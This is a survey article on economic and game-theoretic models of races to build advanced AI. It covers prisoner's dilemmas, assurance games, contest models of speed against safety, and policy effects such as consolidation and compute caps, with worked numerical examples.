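# Economic models of advanced AI risk: races, bargaining, regulation and growth

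## The basic tools: games, bargaining, incentives and growth

The economics of advanced AI risk is the part of economics and political science that studies how fast companies and governments build powerful AI systems when those systems promise large gains but might also cause a catastrophe. It focuses on developers, the companies or state programmes that build frontier AI systems. The subject is usually transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, though some papers refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead. A catastrophe here means irreversible harm from AI that falls on everyone, including the developer.

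The literature is about what happens when those who choose how fast to build AI receive much of the gain and bear little of the harm. Developers still have something to lose, but whether that is enough to slow them down depends on what their rivals do, which promises are credible, how much a regulator can find out, and how large the gain is. Economists had tools for each of these problems long before AI.

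### Equilibrium, externality and the social planner

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Economists use equilibria to predict how players will end up acting. The outcome can be bad, usually because of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who chooses it.

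Suppose two people each keep a boat on the same lake. An extra day of fishing brings an owner 10 coins' worth of fish and costs 12 in smaller future catches, which the two owners bear equally. Each owner sets a gain of 10 against a loss of 6 and goes out, whatever the other does. So both go out, and each ends up 2 coins worse off than if both had stayed ashore. This is still the equilibrium, since an owner who stayed ashore alone would give up 10 to save 6. (Game theorists call a game of this shape a prisoner's dilemma.)

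In the textbook externality, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, the harm falls on outsiders, as when a factory keeps its profit and the neighbours breathe the smoke. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with an AI catastrophe, which hits all the players as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calls the result a hazard externality, in which each of N equal developers counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, or a third if there are three developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) derive a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

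Economists judge how bad an equilibrium is by comparing it with the choice of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. On the lake, the planner compares 10 with 12 and keeps both boats in. Gan uses a different benchmark for racing developers, a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. This leaves out their customers' gains and any losses outside the industry, just as a deal between the two boat owners would ignore the villagers who eat the fish.

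### Bargaining

Bargaining theory studies how people divide the gains from a deal, and why they sometimes fail to reach a deal that would have helped both sides. It can be used to study why the boat owners don't just agree to stay ashore.

An example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) shows one reason bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit both sides. Erika owns a piano worth x to her and y to Peter. If y is larger than x, any price in between leaves both better off, and the total gain is y − x. But neither knows the other's valuation. Suppose each names a price at the same moment, and they trade halfway between the two if Peter's is higher. Erika then does well to name slightly more than x. She loses only the deals where Peter's bid is barely above x, which would have gained her almost nothing, and she gets a better price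 in all the others. Peter bids slightly less than y for the same reason.

If each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and both sides use linear bidding strategies, then in the best equilibrium they trade only when y exceeds x by at least a quarter. They therefore trade in about 28 percent of pairings, although a trade would be worthwhile in 50 percent. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no trading procedure can secure every worthwhile trade if it leaves both sides free to walk away.

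Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the same puzzle to political scientists. War is costly, so two states in a dispute should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that only two obstacles convincingly explain why rational states fail to do so. The first is private information. Each state knows its own strength and resolve and has reason to misrepresent them, much as Erika and Peter do. The second is a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side will later gain by breaking it. If Peter offered to pay for the piano a year after taking it home, and no court could make him pay, Erika would not sell it to him.

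Fearon also mentioned wars that leaders start because they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He thought this mechanism very important in practice, but set it aside because his article was about other causes of war. It is the part of his article closest to the question about AI developers.

### Mechanism design

Mechanism design is the choice of rules for people who hold private information. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, calls it the "engineering" side of economic theory, because the theorist starts from a desired outcome and asks whether any institution would produce it. Maskin elsewhere gives the example of a parent who wants to divide a cake between two children so that both are happy. One child cuts and the other chooses. The cutter expects to get whichever piece the other leaves, so she makes two pieces that she likes equally, and the parent doesn't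 need to know which parts of the cake each child prefers. This rule is incentive compatible, meaning that each party does best by reporting truthfully and acting as intended.

Simply asking people what they know often fails. In Maskin's main example, an energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Oil is the better compromise if the two care mostly about the present, and gas if they care mostly about the future. Only Alice and Bob know which is true. Suppose the authority asks them and tosses a coin when their answers differ. Alice prefers gas to oil either way, so she always answers "future". Bob prefers oil either way, so he always answers "present". The coin therefore decides every time, and the authority picks the right fuel only half the time.

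Maskin then builds a small game in which Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and the cell they land on determines the fuel. Two of the four cells hold oil and gas, and the two where their choices clash hold coal and nuclear power. The only equilibrium yields oil when oil is right and gas when gas is right, even though the authority doesn't know which is right.

Regulators face this problem with ordinary firms. The Nobel Prize's summary of the 2007 award, *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, describes companies that know their own costs of cutting emissions. The regulator must make any company that claims high costs accept a low level of activity in return, or every company will claim high costs. Something similar applies to a developer that knows more than any inspector about how dangerous its systems are.

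### Production functions

Economists use growth theory to study how large the gains from AI might be. The theory rests on the production function, a formula that gives the output for each combination of inputs. A bakery that buys a second oven but hires nobody bakes more bread, though not twice as much, because the bakers become the bottleneck. If the bakery instead uses a machine that kneads, shapes and bakes by itself, adding a second machine doubles the output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about its value.

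Research also has a production function, which relates the effort put in to the ideas that come out. In Gan's model, the research input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of progress. But better AI systems also make research more productive, by a factor of ten over the period the model covers. This feedback is why some growth models produce startling numbers.

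### Hazard, cumulative risk and discounting

Danger usually enters these models as a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over the whole period and call the total H. The cumulative risk, the probability that the catastrophe happens at any time in the period, is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through unharmed. With a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. It falls short of 12 because a catastrophe can only happen once: the hazard of April applies only if the world got through March. Keep the same hazard going for ten years and H is 1.2, which makes the risk about 70 percent.

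Hazards add up over time but probabilities do not, so halving the hazard does not halve the risk. The main scenario in Gan has a 75 percent risk, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard H of about 1.39. Halving H lowers the risk to 50 percent, and halving it again lowers the risk to about 29 percent.

In the more interesting models, the hazard depends on what developers do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or rises as the gap between the leader and the threshold widens.

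Discounting means valuing a gain less the later it arrives. At the rate Gan uses, 0.25 percent a month, a profit of 100 a year from now is worth about 97 today. A developer that discounts has some reason to hurry even if it has no rivals.

### Where the models come from

The oldest direct precursors are the patent-race models of about 1980. Glenn Loury, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz related market structure to how much effort firms put into inventing something. In later models from the 1980s, firms could watch each other's progress, leapfrog each other, and become discouraged when they fell behind. Fudenberg, who contributed to that literature, and Koh point out that research in those models did not expose everyone to a common disaster.

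Mechanism design grew out of a debate in the 1930s over whether central planning could match free markets. Maskin recounts that the debate frustrated Leonid Hurwicz because neither side defined its terms, and that Hurwicz supplied the definitions in his papers of 1960 and 1972. Fearon's article and then Powell (2006) later developed the bargaining theory of war, with Powell tracing several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power.

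Growth theorists have modelled firms that do research for profit since about 1990. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) let machines take over the production of ideas as well as goods. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, describes their work as the start of a line of research that led to models in which growth itself brings existential risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, the wish to finish first can lead developers to skimp on safety.

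### How a model counts as evidence

A correct derivation guarantees its conclusion only where its assumptions hold, and small differences in those assumptions can reverse the result. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the size of the catastrophe does not deter racing, because the risk appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. Fudenberg and Koh prove nearly the opposite: when the hazard is high enough, racing at full speed forever is not an equilibrium. Both proofs can be correct. They seem to reach different conclusions because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that pauses lets safety catch up and so lowers the hazard it faces itself. Neither proof can show whether real developers are in that position.

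A calibration adds numbers to a derivation, some measured and some chosen. In Gan's calibration, three racing developers cross the critical period of AI development in 18 months, and the best common rule for the industry would stretch it to 69 months. The 18 months and the 75 percent risk both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says that such numbers "describe a scenario". Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their compute into making AI more capable, then sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces this. The calibration is therefore not evidence that developers race this hard, but it shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, the assumed pace is not an equilibrium at any strength of competition.

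Experiments test how people, or AI systems, behave in a game. In the two-player game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each player runs a company and chooses safe or unsafe development in every round, for nine rounds on average. The unsafe choice always earns more in that round but builds up a risk of a setback for the eventual winner. The title of a related study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), states its main finding. Results like these can show that a theory of equilibrium gets behaviour wrong, but not that the game resembles the AI industry. One important difference is that in the two-player game, a company that finishes behind never suffers the setback. The risk is therefore private, and the game lacks the externality at the centre of this literature.

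One way to test a model is to compare its predictions with what developers and governments do. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord will not slow the race. Anyone can check in a year or two whether the race slowed, but it will be hard to say why, because that same month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to pace itself, advancing only as fast as safety allows, and several rivals voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh's model is harder to refute because both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard, so either outcome would fit.

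## Two-player games of racing and pausing

The simplest models of an AI race have two players, usually the United States and China. Each chooses either to race, which means developing at full speed, or to pause, which means not advancing at all. A player's best choice depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, and most of the debate is about two rankings.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by racing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation.

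In an assurance game, each side does best by matching the other's choice to race or pause. The game is also called the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a deer only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each goes for the deer only if he expects the other to join him. Hunting deer together and each hunting rabbits are both equilibria, but both hunters prefer the deer. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who keeps to the plan, so they only need enough confidence in each other to cooperate.

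### A worked example

Suppose that mutual pausing gives each side 5. A side that races alone gets a prize of 10 and leaves the other with 0. Two racers expect 5 each, since each has an even chance of the prize. Any racing also brings a catastrophe with probability q, which costs each side 50. One side's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 5 | −50q |
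| Race | 10 − 50q | 5 − 50q |

A side whose rival pauses does better by racing if 10 − 50q is more than 5, which means q is below 10 percent. When q is 4 percent, a lone racer gets 8, so each side is tempted to race. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 3 each, though they would get 5 each if both paused. When q is 20 percent, a lone racer gets 0, so neither side has a reason to leave a mutual pause.

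In the right-hand column, by contrast, where the other side races, racing is worth 5 more than pausing at every value of q, because a side that pauses alone gives up its chance of the prize without reducing the risk. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium even when q is 20 percent and each side's payoff is −5.

Racing yields 50q − 5 less than pausing if the rival pauses and 5 more if the rival races. Pausing is therefore better when the chance that the rival pauses is above 0.1/q. Each side must be more than 80 percent sure that the other will pause when q is 12.5 percent, and more than 50 percent sure when q is 20 percent.

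All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it does, joining a race still gains 5 but costs 50 times the added risk, so it pays only if the second racer adds less than 10 percentage points. Say one racer brings a risk of 20 percent and two bring 35. A lone pauser then gets −10 and a side that joins the race gets −12.5, so pausing is best whatever the rival does and trust no longer matters. But if one racer brings 5 percent and two bring 20, each side wants to race only if the other doesn't. (This is the game of chicken, and in equilibrium one side races while the other lets it.)

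If each project had an independent chance q of causing the catastrophe, the second would add q(1 − q) to the total risk, which passes 10 percentage points when q is about 11.3 percent. The game would then be an assurance game only for q between 10 and 11.3 percent. That range therefore depends heavily on whether two racing projects pose two separate dangers or the first to finish stops the other.

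### The RAND models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build a more general table of the same kind in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets B from adopting it later. Each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that neglects safety. If only one accelerates, the baseline country finishes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

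Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game, which they call a coordination game, if c is larger. The worked example is the limiting case with A = 10, B = 0, x = 0 and c = 50q. If a lone racer won only 70 percent of the time, the gain from racing would fall from 5 to 2, and the dilemma would end at q = 4 percent.

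The title of Abraham and colleagues' report names only one of its two games. They don't estimate A, B, x or c, so we can't use their inequality to determine which game the United States and China are in. They set chicken aside as unrealistic because, in their model, it would require something like a catastrophe with a negative cost. This requirement follows from their assumption that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, which they list as a limitation.

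In a second version, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn interim returns until it does. Slower development can then be stable even where the one-shot game is a dilemma, provided its interim returns are higher. For example, when q is 4 percent, a country gains 3 units by racing alone. If the chance of AGI is 10 percent per round and countries stick to one strategy throughout, slower development has to earn a third of a unit more per round than racing to be stable. It may not, since a racing country presumably gets new products sooner.

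*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support cooperation. Both papers find that shared danger can support it too. In Root, conditions for cooperation appear once the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment.

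### Four worlds and the thresholds between them

Neither side has a head start in the worked example. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state lead in the race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing it. Their preprint has four parameters:

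- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 a safe loss is as good as a safe win, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled ASI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- σ is uncertainty, which makes a lead count for less.

A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins causes none. Each state has one threshold for C above which it pauses if its rival pauses, and a higher one above which it pauses even if its rival races:

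C₁ = W(1 − e^(−B))p / (1 − s) − 1

C₂ = sW(e^B − 1)p / (1 − s) − 1

Here s is 0.85, the chance that a racer's win is safe, B is (1 − s)/σ, and p is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. For two states that are level, p is a half, and the three settings that the authors plot work out as follows:

| Setting | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
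| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first setting, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, a case Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game (Trust), and above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does (Safe Harmony). Doubling σ lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners gives a state less of an advantage when the outcome depends more on luck.

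The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. If the leader has a head start of 0.2 in the first setting, it wins 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the laggard races, cutting corners in the hope of overtaking. Both race below that range, and both pause above it.

Safe Harmony is possible in this model, even though pausing alone never helped in the worked example, because a state that pauses can still win. When the states are level in the first setting, one that pauses while the other races reaches ASI first about 18 percent of the time, and does so safely. "Pausing" here means slow and perfectly safe development, much like the baseline strategy in the RAND report. The model has no payoff for a moratorium under which nobody builds ASI. The description of σ as uncertainty about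 whether ASI is possible doesn't quite fit either, since one of the two states always wins.

### The race as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote that ASI would give whoever has it complete dominance over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman grant this, and also that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what a state would gain by winning the race.

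Rivals who saw a state building an AI system that could overwhelm the armies of great powers would have reason to attack before it was finished. If the state lost control of the system, it could be overwhelmed too. Such a large advantage would probably require a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and that would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states. A state that considers these risks should prefer mutual restraint to winning.

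In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first. With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will. They conclude that inspections would not have to be close to perfect, and they think inspections are practical because rivals could easily spot the enormous data centres an ASI project needs. They concede that this might change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less compute.

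The 11 percent figure depends heavily on the payoffs, though. In another example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers a Chinese ASI just as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build one. Restraint is so much less attractive in this example because it leaves out war and the concentration of power.

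*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, calculates when one game turns into the other. Both sides get 0 if nobody builds ASI. If one side wins and keeps control of its ASI, it gets W and the other side gets −W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides get −D. A side that builds alone therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD. This falls below 0 when q is above W/(W + D), which makes mutual pausing an equilibrium. The threshold is 10 percent if D is 9 times W, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W.

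The post responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails with AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but Ash argues that with AGI, building and firing are the same act and the loser cannot retaliate. The formula gives 50% only if doom is no worse than victory is good. It also omits the cost of losing, so the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

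That is correct, but the fear of losing still matters because it raises the trust that a pause needs. If the lone pauser in the worked example gets −10 before any catastrophe, two racers expect 0 each. The threshold stays at 10 percent, but at q = 20 percent each side must now be 67 percent sure that the other will pause, up from 50 percent.

The value of winning is also disputable. One commenter on the post points out that a leader might see fast ASI as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The post's author doubts that government leaders think this way, but allows that the heads of AI companies might. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether going fast is even in the racers' own selfish interest.

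### Leaders who doubt the danger

The outcome of all these games depends on how dangerous the players believe racing to be. *Why AGI is not like climate change*, an essay on a personal website, accepts that the race may really be a stag hunt but argues that it remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as both players believe they can race and win. Abraham and colleagues likewise make the outcome depend on how the two governments judge the risks.

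One government that doubts the danger is enough to start a race. Suppose one government puts q at 4 percent and the other at 20. The first races whatever the second does. If the second knows this, it races too, because racing is always the better response to a rival that races in that table, even though it expects a payoff of −5. For a pause to hold, each government must take the danger seriously and believe that the other does.

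The LessWrong post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and that most heads of Western AI companies signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. But these people run companies, and the post uses their views to argue that cooperation with China is possible. Its only evidence from the Chinese side is a mention of loss of control in a speech by Xi Jinping, which the post's author finds hard to interpret.

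Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. Most of this dates from 2023 and 2024. It is also weak evidence about C, because a government can found a safety institute and still think victory is worth the risk.

### Timing, partial effort and learning

In each of these tables, the players choose once or settle on one strategy for the whole race, so the tables don't show when to pause or for how long. A leader might want to race now and stop just short of the dangerous stage. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a game with several moves, pausing would be rational until a little more safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

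Developers who continue development also decide how much to spend on safety, and the two-row table omits this choice. Roussel and colleagues guess that a middle course, continuing while spending on safety, would be best only under quite specific conditions.

The tables also fix q in advance, whereas real governments would learn about it from tests and accidents. In the worked example, a serious accident could raise both governments' estimates from 4 percent to 20 percent, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even if the prize stayed the same. Years without an accident could lower the estimates again. A pause makes these changes harder to predict, because it gives researchers time to study the danger but may also stop the work that would have revealed it.

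## Contest models of speed against safety

A developer that keeps going must also decide how much care to take. Economists model this choice as a contest, a game in which each competitor can raise its chance of winning a prize. In the AI versions, a developer raises its chance by giving up safety, and decides only once how much to give up.

### Racing to the Precipice

The oldest of these models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

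A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in skill, and a slightly less careful team can overtake almost any rival.

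Suppose two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's. They are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

- It overtakes the rival if the rival was ahead by less than ε, which adds ε/µ to its chance of winning.
- Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
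- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(2e)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity makes both teams choose full safety.

With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε still adds ε/µ to a team's chance of winning, but the team would have won anyway only one time in n. As n grows, each team worries less about the danger from its own AI because it probably won't be the team that builds one. Safety falls to µ/(en), so when µ = e, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent.

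The teams choose differently again if both know that one leads by Δ in skill. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, and its payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore gives up as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, so two teams of nearly equal skill take almost no care.

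If each of two teams knows only its own skill x, it chooses s = x/(1 + e), or full safety if that is more than 1, so the weaker teams gamble. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
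| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's skill, including their own. Knowing only one's own skill can be more or less dangerous than knowing everyone's, depending on the setting. When teams know only their own skill, a winner is dangerous only if it is unskilled and every other team is even less skilled, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When all skills are public, the winner can be dangerous if the top two teams are close in skill, which remains fairly likely.

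This also produces an exception to the rule that more teams bring more risk. If teams know only their own skill, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 1.3 percent with five teams and 3 percent with two, because the best of five teams is rarely unskilled.

### Luck and secrecy

The highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. A parameter m, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

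Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners if luck will probably determine the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy helps. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, close rivals take the big risks, and they quickly become more careful once a small lead stops being decisive. Under secrecy the danger comes mostly from weak states, which keep gambling at lower levels of decisiveness. So the model doesn't support a general rule on whether AI developers should publish how capable their systems are.

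In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival powers, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader chooses not to use the risky technology unless it catches up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's system contribute to the danger. When states don't know their own capability and enmity is at its highest, each state chooses half as much safety if the winner's and loser's systems contribute equally to the danger (unless both states would otherwise have been fully safe). Half the benefit of a state's care now goes to its rival when the rival wins, and a hostile state doesn't value that benefit.

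The historical examples in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper include the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The case fits the prediction that a state which thinks it is behind will take risks. But it doesn't test that prediction, because the paper's four cases were chosen to illustrate four combinations of secrecy and lead. Building many missiles also doesn't show that the United States built them carelessly.

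### Splitting a budget between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues attribute the trade-off to scarce resources. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but leaves less for safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and a catastrophe is more likely when it does.

Firms keep racing even above the critical market size, the number of firms beyond which each expects to lose from AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an account by her employer, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

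Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, while above that size it makes AGI more dangerous.

A small example with the same ingredients, but with simple formulas that are not theirs, shows how this reversal can happen. Each firm spends a share a of its budget on speed. If it reaches AGI first, it causes a catastrophe with probability a. Winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that wins therefore expects (1 − a) − a, or 1 − 2a. Raising a makes it win more often but lowers what it wins, and the two effects together are worth 1 − 4a. Winning also ends the race, so the firm gives up its stake in a race that would otherwise have continued. If that stake is worth U, the firm stops adding speed when 1 − 4a = U, which means that

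a = (1 − U)/4

The risk is 25 percent if the stake has no value, lower if its value is positive, and higher if its value is negative. With three firms and a risk of 25 percent, each firm has a 25 percent chance of winning safely and the same chance of suffering a catastrophe. These cancel out, so three is the critical number of firms.

In this example, firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. With no rivals and all its spending on speed, a poor firm would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and a rich firm would take one.

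| Firms | Risk if all are poor | Risk if all are rich |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |
| 10 | 29% | 31% |

Richer firms reach the end of the race sooner, so they discount their stakes less. With one or two firms the stake is positive, so being rich makes it more valuable and the firms are in less of a hurry to end the race by winning. With five or ten firms the stake is negative, and being rich makes it more negative. The table also shows that fragmentation increases the risk, which is 29 percent with ten poor firms and 14 percent with one rich firm that has the same total budget.

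The critical number of firms depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the harm were ten times the value of a safe win, the critical number in the example would be 2.1.

### Policies that change the contest

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can improve welfare, though each does so only in some circumstances.

Consolidation lowers the risk by reducing the number of rivals. Dziuda suggests combining it with support for the firms that remain. In the example, closing one of two poor firms lowers the risk from 24 to 22 percent, while merging them and keeping both budgets lowers it to 21 percent. But consolidation also gives fewer people control of a very powerful technology. This drawback is not part of the calculation, and it was one of Katzke and Futerman's reasons for not wanting to win the race.

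Limits on resources, such as a cap or tax on compute, delay AGI in every case. They also make it safer if the industry is above the critical size, but more dangerous if it is below, because they take away money that firms would partly have spent on safety. A government would therefore need to know whether its industry is above or below that size. That depends on how much firms value winning and how much they fear a catastrophe, which are hard to measure.

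A commitment device can help even the firm that binds itself. If the firm convinces its rivals that it will go more slowly and carefully, they slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. The example works the same way, because a more careful rival makes each firm's stake in the race worth more. A cautious public project can have a similar effect on private firms. The Harris School of Public Policy says Switzerland is pursuing something like this.

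The model could also explain why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in the race. A rule that binds all firms reduces the pressure to cut corners, so a firm might want one purely out of self-interest. This is plausible, but public statements alone are not enough to tell this motive from sincere concern or a wish to burden smaller rivals.

### When an extra rival makes the race safer

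A year earlier, one of the three authors had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025). In that model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest developer passes an unknown threshold. All developers end up equally loose, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. A more careful developer would fall behind without making anyone safer, because the risk depends only on the loosest one.

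In this model, losing safely has a payoff of 0 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −1. Suppose winning has a payoff of only 0.1. The parameter α represents decisiveness. If α is 3, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7 percent with two developers, 4.5 percent with five and 2.6 percent with ten. If α is 30, the figures are 42, 32 and 21 percent. The risk is highest with two developers, even though a single developer would take no risk. At 42 percent, each developer expects a payoff of about −0.39, though each would get 0.05 if both kept to a safe level.

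The two models reach opposite results because they differ on whose system is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When more teams join, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a reckless developer endangers itself even if it loses the race, so the risk it takes by cutting corners hardly falls as others join. The benefit falls more, because a small improvement is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, so each developer has more reason to be careful.

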